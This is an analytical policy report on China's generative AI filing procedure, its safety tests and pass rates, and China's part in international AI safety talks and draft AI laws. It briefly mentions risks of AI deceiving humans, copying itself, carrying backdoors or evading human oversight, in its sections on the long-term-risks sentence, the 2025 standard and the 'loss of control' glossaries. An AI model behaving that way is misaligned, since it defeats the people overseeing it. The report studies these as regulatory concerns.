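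5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service passes, the office sends the application up to the CAC. If it fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
6. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out a technical review. It then issues a filing number, or the company has to start the filing over.

The company submits a thick file that includes the safety assessment report, user agreement, privacy policy, rules for the workers who label training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The company also describes its algorithm, training data and content moderation.

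The company must supply some test accounts with its moderation filters on and some with them off, so that testers can see what the model itself produces. Both the 2024 and the 2025 documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. A company therefore cannot reach the pass mark by filtering the output of a model that would otherwise fail, though it can still use such a filter in the finished product.

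Under TC260-003, a company could do the safety assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. Either way, the report had to mark every clause as "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". A company that assessed itself needed the signatures of its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment, though one person could sign in two capacities. Missing a requirement did not automatically end the application. The company could explain what it had tried and how it planned to meet the requirement, and the report would then conclude that the service "partially" met the requirements. The decision was up to the officials who received the report.

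The 2025 standard sets out an assessment method, the expected results and a judgment of compliant or non-compliant for each item. It has no rules on signatures or on the report's overall conclusion.

A service without a filing number has trouble reaching users. Han Kun reported in August 2023 that a leading app store operator had announced on 31 July, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. The operator told developers that their apps lacked the licences required in China and pointed them to the deep synthesis provisions. Pi and colleagues report that some app stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list a new app. Forced takedowns, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability are among the possible consequences of not filing that they list. Local governments also encourage registration.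 Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

The public sees little of what companies submit. The CAC publishes approved entries in downloadable lists with no search function. For algorithm filings, the lists give the company and product names, the type of algorithm, its purpose and the filing number. Officials do not publish the assessment reports, so outsiders cannot look up how a service scored.

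### Filing, registration and the latest count

A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model can use a simpler process called registration (*dengji*). Registration applies when the product calls the filed model directly, through a programming interface or otherwise, and offers the public a service that meets the opinion-and-mobilisation test. A bank that runs a customer chatbot on a filed model, for example, would register the chatbot without submitting a safety assessment report, and would receive a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

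The sources differ on who decides a registration. The CAC's notices assign the decision to local internet offices, while the Guangzhou guide lists the same six steps for filings and registrations, possibly merging the two for brevity. Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without substantive approval beforehand.

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier totals appear in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and in two reports from the business news outlet Yicai, *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

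| Date | Filings | Registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed 446 filings and 330 registrations in 2025, and 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026. Registration has become the more common route, with 224 registrations to 133 filings in September and October. A growing share of the products that reach the public therefore relies on a safety assessment that another company wrote.

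These totals are separate from the much larger algorithm registry. If an article reports "more than 5,000" Chinese generative AI filings, the figure is probably a count of algorithms.

Foreign companies also file their services. Apple completed filing "Apple Intelligence" for tablets and laptops in November 2026, according to a headline published alongside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

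### The 31 risks

The 2024 and 2025 documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups, for judging a model's answers. The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information | 400 |
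| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 450 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | harm to health, defamation, invasion of privacy | 140 |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | badly wrong or useless answers in medicine, finance or counselling | 40 |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, three quarters of which concern the first two groups. The company chooses the subjects of the other 870 and must update the question bank at least once a month.

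The keyword library needs at least 10,000 words, including at least 200 for each risk in the values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company should update it weekly. The minimums for each category total only 2,500 words, so the company again decides most of the content. Companies use the library to filter training data, catch forbidden requests from users and check answers automatically.

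### Pass rates

Testing starts with the training data. Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning mainly that it contains one of the first 29 risks, the company must not collect from that source. It repeats the check after collection and must drop any source that fails. It then filters the data and samples it again.

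| Test | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | at least 4,000 items in all; 96% clean | at least 4,000 items for each type of data; 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | at least 10% of all data; 98% clean | at least 10% of each type; 98% clean |
| Safe answers | at least 90% of 1,000 or more questions, in three checks: by people, by keywords and by a classifier | at least 90% of 1,000 or more questions, in two checks: by people and by software |
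| Required refusals | at least 95% of 300 or more questions | the same |
| Wrongful refusals | at most 5% of 300 or more questions | the same |

A classifier here is a smaller model that sorts text or images into categories, such as "discriminatory" and "not discriminatory". "Type of data" means text, images, audio or video, so a company that trains on all four must now have people check 16,000 items instead of 4,000.

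The refusal tests use two separate question banks. One has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, spread over the 17 risks in the values and discrimination groups. The other has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

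Without the second question bank, a company could pass the safety test with a model that refused every question, since a refusal contains none of the 31 risks. Because wrongful refusals are limited, the model has to answer questions about Chinese politics and history, and the 90 per cent rule requires those answers to be acceptable.

The 2025 standard puts the 5 per cent limit on bad sources and the 90 per cent rule for answers in its main text. The sample sizes, the refusal rates and the 96 and 98 per cent targets are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the whole standard is recommended rather than mandatory. These distinctions may matter little in practice, because Pi and colleagues find that the standard now serves as the benchmark for large-model filing.

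### A worked example

Suppose people check a model's answers to 1,000 questions from the bank and find 912 acceptable. The model scores 91.2 per cent and passes this check with 12 more acceptable answers than it needed. It would still need to pass the software check and both refusal tests.

A different sample of 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is √(0.912 × 0.088 / 1,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Two standard errors either way give a range from about 89.4 to 93.0 per cent, so the model's true rate could be just under 90 per cent. A model with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would score 912 or more about one time in nine.

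| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of scoring at least 900 out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

The test distinguishes well between models with true pass rates of 88 and 92 per cent, but a model at exactly 90 per cent has about an even chance of passing. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 document adds a margin for chance. Requiring 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is at least 90 per cent would raise the pass mark to about 916 out of 1,000.

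These figures apply when the questions are drawn at random from a very large bank. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample contains half of them, and the chance variation of the model's sample score around its score on the full bank is about 30 per cent smaller.

The refusal tests are noisier because they use fewer questions. A model passes if it wrongly refuses no more than 15 of 300 questions, or 5 per cent. A model with a true rate of 6 per cent would still pass slightly more than a quarter of the time.

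Some real models score close to the pass mark. In *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*, Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) used questions modelled on these requirements and scored GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, at 91.6 per cent and the smaller DeepSeek-7B at 86.4 per cent. This was an academic test graded by AI models, so the scores do not show how either model did in a filing.

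The company's control over its own assessment is probably a bigger weakness than chance. The company writes the questions, draws the sample and may mark the answers. Neither document limits how often it can repeat the test before writing the report. With five independent attempts, a model with a true rate of 89 per cent would have about a 60 per cent chance of passing the human check at least once.

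The pass marks are also averages over all the risks, so a model could give an unacceptable answer to every question about separatism, behave perfectly otherwise, and still be expected to pass both tests on paper. If each bank is of minimum size and gives separatism its minimum share, the model would fail 50 of the 2,000 questions in the main bank (2.5 per cent) and fail to refuse 20 of the 500 in the refusal bank (4 per cent). A provincial official would be very unlikely to approve such a chatbot, which is one reason why the officials' own tests probably matter more than the company's percentages.

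### The sentence on long-term risks

One sentence in the fourth chapter of TC260-003 tells providers to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also tells them to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

No test in the document enforces this sentence, because the safety assessment covers chapters 5 to 8 and the sentence is in chapter 4. None of the 31 risks mentions malware, weapons, deception or self-replication. A tester might count a recipe for a nerve agent as "other content prohibited by laws" or as a danger to health, but no rule required a company to include such a question in its question bank. A question bank that checks single answers is also a poor way to find out whether a model can copy itself to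 another computer.

The 2025 standard drops the sentence. The most likely reason is that the new standard has an assessment method for each requirement, and an assessor could not easily mark "pay close attention to long-term risks" as met or unmet. By then TC260 had also addressed weapons and loss of control in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Still, the sentence had been the only mention of such dangers in the filing requirements, which became a national standard without it.

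### Other changes in the 2025 standard

Several other rules from 2024 disappeared as well:

- A company that built on another firm's foundation model had to choose one that was already on file. The new standard has no such rule. Registration still depends on a filed model, so a company that builds on an unfiled one presumably has to take it through a full filing.
- Companies had to assess the supply chain of their chips, software and computing power, above all whether supplies would continue. CSET's translators had singled out this clause as a notable addition to the 2024 text.
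- Companies could not train on information that Chinese law blocks online. The filters for illegal and unhealthy content remain.
- A provider had to take measures such as suspending service when a user entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Providers now set their own limit and announce it.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's text also adds a requirement that companies regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This is the closest the standard comes to checking for behaviour that ordinary questions would not reveal. However, the standard does not prescribe a test, and the assessor only checks that the company has a detection method and records of using it.

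A separate section covers models that run on a phone or another device, because a provider cannot monitor every exchange on a device that may be offline. The user must activate the service through an official channel, a security module on the device must screen answers and keep logs, and the provider must send new keyword lists whenever the device is connected. Companies completed ten filings for on-phone services between July and October 2026.

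CSET's translators doubt that officials can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### Duties after launch

A provider must display the filed model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. It must report changes to its filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty if it closes the service. The 2025 standard also requires the provider to have a complaints channel and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. If the provider trains on what users type, it must give them an easy way to opt out, such as an option no more than four clicks from the main screen.

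After an important update to the model, the standard requires the company to organise a new safety assessment in-house, but it does not require officials to test the model again. This is a weak point because, as the standard is written, a company could replace the model in a filed chatbot with a much more capable one and assess the change itself. Local offices may ask for more.

Since September 2025, separate regulations have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry visible or embedded identifiers, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). As part of the filing assessment, the 2025 standard also requires the assessor to check that labels on images, videos and similar content meet national rules.

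In 2026 the government issued final measures on "human-like interaction services", which include chatbots that act as a friend or partner. Han Kun's April 2026 overview of Chinese AI law describes the measures as the latest in a series of rules for particular uses that began with recommendation algorithms. The CAC's notice for September and October already includes one human-like interaction service among the 133 new filings.

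By early September 2026, a national campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content, Xinhua reported from CAC figures. The authorities had also acted against more than 49,000 accounts and over 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted AI-made false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and content that harms minors. The CAC's published examples included accounts that swapped in the faces and voices of public figures, and platforms whose AI characters had sexually explicit pictures or dialogue.

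The companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the best-known Chinese chatbots, tightened their review of training data and answers during the campaign, according to the CAC. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo rechecked apps they already listed. The totals show that, after launch, officials focus on the same kinds of content that the question banks cover. The totals do not separate unfiled services from filed ones that broke the rules, so they cannot be used to judge how well the filing tests work.

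The number of users partly explains that effort. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by June 2026, 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026).

### A power over releases

The filing procedure let Chinese officials examine a generative AI service before its public release and refuse to let it open, a power that most Western regulators lacked in 2023. That power is relevant to catastrophic risk, even though the filing tests measure whether a chatbot causes political or social offence.

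Later Western rules mostly work differently. California's SB 53, for example, does not make developers wait for state approval. Britain's algorithm register, which Pi and colleagues compare with the Chinese one, covers tools that public bodies use. A department can still use a tool it fails to register.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose extending the Chinese procedure. They accept that the current rules mainly concern content and security, but want regulators to add evaluations for catastrophic risks and to require frontier developers to commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Companies already assess their services before launch, provincial offices run tests, and the CAC can withhold a filing number, so an official test of whether a model helps with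 biological weapons could use the same process.

This argument is persuasive about the institution but less so about the tests. Zhang and colleagues also read the numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard as a sign that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. That reading is generous, because a 90 per cent pass rate measures how often a model's answers are acceptable, and a model can become far more capable while its score stays the same. A test of dangerous capability measures what a model can do when a skilled person tries to get the most out of it, which takes different experts and far more time per question.

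Like the Interim Measures, the power does not cover models used only inside a company, and it may not cover open weights released without a service. Officials would also need the skill to judge what they received, and Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed technical submissions companies already send them.

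## Early talks with Western governments, 2023 to 2025

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, less than three months after China's Interim Measures took effect. China took part, and the main subject was frontier AI, a category that China's own rules did not mention. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, ministers and companies met in Seoul a week later, and Paris hosted another summit in February 2025. These meetings give some evidence on whether governments misunderstand each other when their rules use different names for what they regulate.

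### Bletchley, November 2023

The British government invited China to the summit despite considerable controversy, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025). China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. He said China would work with Western governments to manage the risks of AI, RTHK reported in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

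Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. It defines "frontier" AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of frontier AI, whereas the Interim Measures address service providers.

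China was able to sign the declaration without changing any of its rules. The declaration sets no threshold, requires no test, and lets each country classify risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It also mentions deceptive content and disinformation, which the CAC had been regulating for years.

Chinese journalists had a ready translation for "frontier AI". 环球网, the website of the state-run *Global Times*, used 前沿人工智能 (*qianyan rengong zhineng*) when it quoted the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. It then reported that the declaration drew particular attention to the large language models that OpenAI, Meta, Google and others were developing. The declaration's English text does not name any company or use the phrase "large language model". The writer seems to have explained an unfamiliar category through a familiar one, which made frontier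 AI look like an American product.

The *Global Times* used the term 前沿人工智能技术, "frontier AI technology", in a summary that omits the comparison with today's most advanced models. It also translated "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as something like "problems of unconscious control", without mentioning alignment. These are press versions, not government translations, so they are weak evidence of how the Chinese delegation understood the text.

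Chinese participants publicly complained about the guest list. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who attended, told the *Global Times* that the next summit would be better with forty or more countries. The Chinese delegation asked that developing countries get a larger say in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

Wu also promoted a Chinese document at the summit, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched less than a month before supporting the British one. Under one of its articles, suppliers of AI "products and services" to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and nobody should use a technological lead to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. China's domestic rules also focus on services and their influence on public opinion,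 and the article applies the same concerns to foreign policy.

Several of China's best-known AI researchers had already used the British term in October 2023, when they joined Western colleagues in Oxford and signed a letter warning of "uncontrolled frontier AI development". The letter came out of the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao founded with Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research lists four more meetings, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

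### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their officials should discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Drawing on briefings by American officials, Han (2024) reported in the *South China Morning Post* article *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* that the two sides would discuss how each defined "risk" and "safety". The American officials expected no joint statement.

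Yang Tao, the Chinese foreign ministry's director-general for North America and Oceania, led a delegation from several agencies, including the CAC, the industry and science ministries and the state planning commission. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Each government then published its own account. The White House released its *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reproduced the Chinese ministry's text, and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's website, gives an English version.

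| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI risk and safety; the risks of "advanced AI systems" | the risks of AI technology, global governance and other concerns of each side |
| What AI should be | safe, secure and trustworthy | beneficial, safe (*anquan*) and fair |
| Route to common rules | building a global consensus on that basis | a global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel |
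| Complaint | misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
| Next step | keeping lines of communication open while managing competition | carrying out what the two presidents agreed |

Neither government's published account contains "frontier", "generative" or "large model". Both accounts refer to AI in general, so the different terms in the two governments' domestic rules cannot have caused much difficulty in the published wording.

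The word *anquan* is a more likely source of confusion, because it means both "safe" and "secure", so a translator of the American formula "safe, secure and trustworthy" needs another word for "secure". *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024), a brief on a later American-led meeting from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), uses 安全、可靠和值得信赖, or "*anquan*, reliable and trustworthy". "Reliable" loses part of the American meaning, because a reliable system works as intended but may not withstand attack.

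Washington objected to what China did with AI, and Beijing objected to American restrictions, most famously the export controls on advanced chips. Neither complaint required terms to be defined. RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, called the Chinese protest a key point in Beijing's account and doubted that talks on AI could stay separate from the wider relationship.

The Geneva meeting between the United States and China produced no cooperation project and no new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares the meeting to setting up the table. The two governments agreed to hold a new dialogue in May 2026, under a different American president.

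### Seoul, May 2024

A week after Geneva, South Korea and Britain held the second summit. On its opening day, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The companies promised to develop and deploy their "frontier AI models and systems" responsibly, according to the opening text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They also promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, in France, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough.

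Chinese law did not require this kind of commitment. A company with a filing number has shown that its chatbot gives acceptable answers. Under the voluntary Seoul pledge, the company would also have to decide in advance which dangers would make it stop work on a model, including an unreleased one. Two more Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit in 2025, according to Singer and colleagues.

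More Chinese companies adopted a domestic version. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments under an industry alliance that MIIT guides. Zhang and colleagues quote a promise to assess safety "before models and services are made public". This wording adds models to services, the usual object of Chinese regulation, and still ties the assessment to public release.

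China's government did not go as far as Zhipu. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks. China attended but did not join the agreement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions models that help build biological and chemical weapons. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) adds models that find ways to evade human oversight.

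Beijing gave no public explanation for this decision, and several are plausible. Thresholds and shared testing guidelines would have committed the government to specific technical work, which the Bletchley text did not. The organisers had also invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not to the leaders' session the day before, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Brazil and Ireland, which had also attended Bletchley, are missing too from the countries named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), so absence from the list does not by itself indicate a dispute over frontier AI.

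### Whom to call in Beijing

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, new government bodies for studying and testing advanced models. The British institute planned to examine, for example, whether a language model helps a novice launch a cyberattack. Its staff had no obvious counterpart in China. The CAC had the most power over Chinese models, but its filing tests did not require questions on cyberattacks or weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025) write in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules.

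Some Chinese organisations did part of this work. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the research group IAPS, searched public sources for government-linked bodies whose activities resembled those of the British and American institutes. The candidates included BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute. All three test models for the content risks that concern the government and for dangers such as advice on making hazardous chemicals. Singer and colleagues find that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

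Several Chinese groups wanted to be the country's official AI safety institute. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute. In July the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, without specifying which risks it meant. An official from Jiangsu province then wrote about both "frontier safety technology" and the safety of "general-purpose large models" in a single *People's Daily* article. New institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. According to Singer and colleagues, the open questions were the institute's form, leadership and membership.

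In November 2024 the AI safety institutes of other countries held their first network meeting in San Francisco. That week, Elmgren and Guest pointed out in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* that China still had no institute to send.

### Paris and the China AI Safety and Development Association

The American position had changed by the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain did not sign the summit's declaration. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as Xi's special envoy, but the delegation kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

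At a side event, Chinese experts introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The event's registration page called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* records. The association is a network of existing institutions and has no laboratory of its own. The participants that Singer and colleagues discuss include:

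- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses;
- BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under MIIT that mostly promotes industry and had little history in AI safety.

Its best-known figures are Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now heads Tsinghua's CISS, became its public advocate. None of the institutions listed above belongs to the CAC. China thus created a separate body to deal with foreign counterparts and left the content regulator's job unchanged.

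At its launch, the association did not test models itself, and Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research team or budget. Britain's institute, by contrast, had begun with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The Chinese association's website was only in English, which suggests it was meant for a foreign audience. Fu said the association was set up with government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government had provided it.

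Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before *anquan* and uses the term "research network", while its English name puts safety first and uses "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders wanted to stress safety abroad and development at home, and perhaps to avoid confusion with the international network of safety institutes.

Singer and colleagues print the English and Chinese versions of the document that the association presented in Paris, which show similar differences. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese has only 进行预警, "give early warning". The English is therefore closer to the Seoul agreement, which China had not joined. In another article, the English version supports action against "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", where the Chinese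 refers only to making and spreading false information. Both versions refer to the "most advanced" AI systems and to "dangerous models" but do not use the term "frontier AI", so the drafters could discuss severe risks from models without borrowing the British label.

CnAISDA later took on a small domestic role. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it convened the session at which companies updated their safety commitments, and five more firms signed. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new commitments include assessing the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". "Frontier" here describes areas of use, so the phrase does not amount to a promise about frontier models.

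### Two glossaries

The most careful work on vocabulary took place in unofficial talks. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's CISS have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Diplomats call such talks "track two" because the participants do not negotiate for their governments. Early on, the participants identified the lack of shared definitions as a "limiting factor" in understanding each other, according to a Brookings event transcript (2025).

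Each side responded with its own list of terms, although people often describe the two as a single shared glossary. The American list is Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and the Chinese one began with Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). Most of the early entries concern weapons, command and human control. The Chinese team noted where a term had no exact equivalent. For instance, it matched "chain of command" to the Chinese military's "command relationship" and described "meaningful human control" as a scholars' concept with no official military standing.

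Both teams then moved on to wider risks, proposing 20 risk-related terms in Munich in February 2025 and each defining nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American list has no entry for frontier AI, generative AI or large models, so nobody used it to settle the difference in regulatory terms. The omission may only reflect the dialogue's military focus.

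The exercise could uncover differences in how the two sides defined a term, such as "loss of control". The American definition covers situations in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one. Under that definition, people lose control if a system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives", or if they cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Taken literally, the first half would cover an ordinary malfunction, such as a delivery robot going to the wrong door.

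The Chinese entry also includes loss of control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a phrase from the 2025 AI Safety Governance Framework that refers to terrorists learning from a model how to build a weapon. English-speaking specialists would usually call this misuse and use "loss of control" for a system that escapes its operators, so two negotiators could agree to "prevent loss of control" while thinking of different dangers.

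Definitions can differ just as much among speakers of the same language. The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of a nation's population, or make half its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20 per cent of the population is nearly 70 million people. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with California's SB 53.

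### Did the words get in the way?

Differences in terminology did not keep China out of talks on severe risks. At Bletchley, China signed a statement about frontier AI less than three months after bringing into force rules that did not use the term. Zhipu accepted the same term six months later. However, China's signature is poor evidence that the two sides agreed on the details, since the statement was loose enough to suit almost any national system.

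The track-two participants, who had spent years in these conversations, support a more modest claim. In their view, missing definitions had limited the talks. Their evidence comes mainly from military AI, though, and they dealt with the problem by writing definitions down. Needing a glossary is not a sign that talks are failing, since the European Union and the United States, allies who share a working language, also compiled one, the EU-U.S. TTC's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*.

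Political explanations have more direct support, because the governments and their advisers gave them openly. At Geneva each side complained about the other's conduct. In a Paris speech, which Tsinghua's CISS published as *人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰* (2025), Fu Ying blamed geopolitics and said that "some countries are trying to shut down collaborative platforms". The US government had also placed BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Singer and colleagues expect the listing to make contact with CnAISDA's members harder. Official statements may leave out other reasons, however, because governments are more likely to complain about sanctions than to admit that they misunderstood a word.

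In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025), Tsinghua fellow Dong Ting treats the choice of words as part of the rivalry. Dong argues that American talk of existential risk from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and makes its companies both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it. China's phrase, "AI safety is a global public good", challenges that position. On this view, even a perfect translation would not help much, because the dispute is over who gets to define the problem. The argument fits Chinese demands for a larger role for the United Nations and developing countries, but is harder to square with the Chinese scientists who adopted the term "frontier AI", apparently because they shared the worry behind it.

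China's choice to regulate services probably affected the talks more through institutions than through vocabulary. It gave a content regulator the leading role at home, and China went fifteen months after Bletchley without a recognised counterpart to the Western institutes. The effect was only partial, because China sent other ministries to the summits and the delay was partly due to competition among Chinese institutions.

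Governments also differed over whether to work with a Chinese counterpart when one existed. Singapore and the United States both signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, and so used the same language about frontier AI. But Singaporean officials collaborated with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, while the American government had BAAI on a trade blacklist.

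## Drafts of a general AI law, 2023 to 2026

Three groups of Chinese legal scholars published proposals for a general AI law between August 2023 and November 2026. The proposals include rules for objects other than public services, and would place extra duties on foundation models, "critical AI" or systems poorly matched to their tasks. They have no legal force, but they show which alternatives Chinese experts took seriously.

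### The official plan

The draft AI law on the State Council's 2023 legislative plan progressed more slowly than some observers expected. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that China might enact a comprehensive law that year, but it did not. That May, Xinhua's *China's State Council outlines legislative priorities for 2025* (2025) highlighted other bills, including a financial law and a law on national development planning.

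On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the legislature's standing committee both published plans that mention AI. In its preface, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in the National Law Review. This wording is less specific than the 2023 entry, because it could mean one statute or several. In its more cautious plan, quoted in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), the standing committee tells the responsible bodies to proceed with research and drafting and leaves review to be arranged "as circumstances allow". Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar, told the newspaper that AI was among the preparatory items.

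In the latest statement, on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, said that China would accelerate "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). At the legislature's annual session earlier that year, the justice minister, He Rong, had similarly spoken of faster research on AI legislation. A July digest from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所) carried the headline that the planning commission would speed up the AI law.

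None of these announcements mentions the State Council submitting a bill to the legislature. Caixin noted on 4 November that China still had no national law devoted to AI. As far as the public record shows, the general law has not moved beyond the drafting stage.

### The Cybersecurity Law amendment

The legislature did pass one provision on AI in October 2025, when it added an article on AI safety and development to the Cybersecurity Law through an amendment effective 1 January 2026 (China Services Info, *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*). Wang Xiang, a spokesman for the legislature, said the revision would address the challenges AI poses to the online environment and promote the technology's orderly development (Cao 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*).

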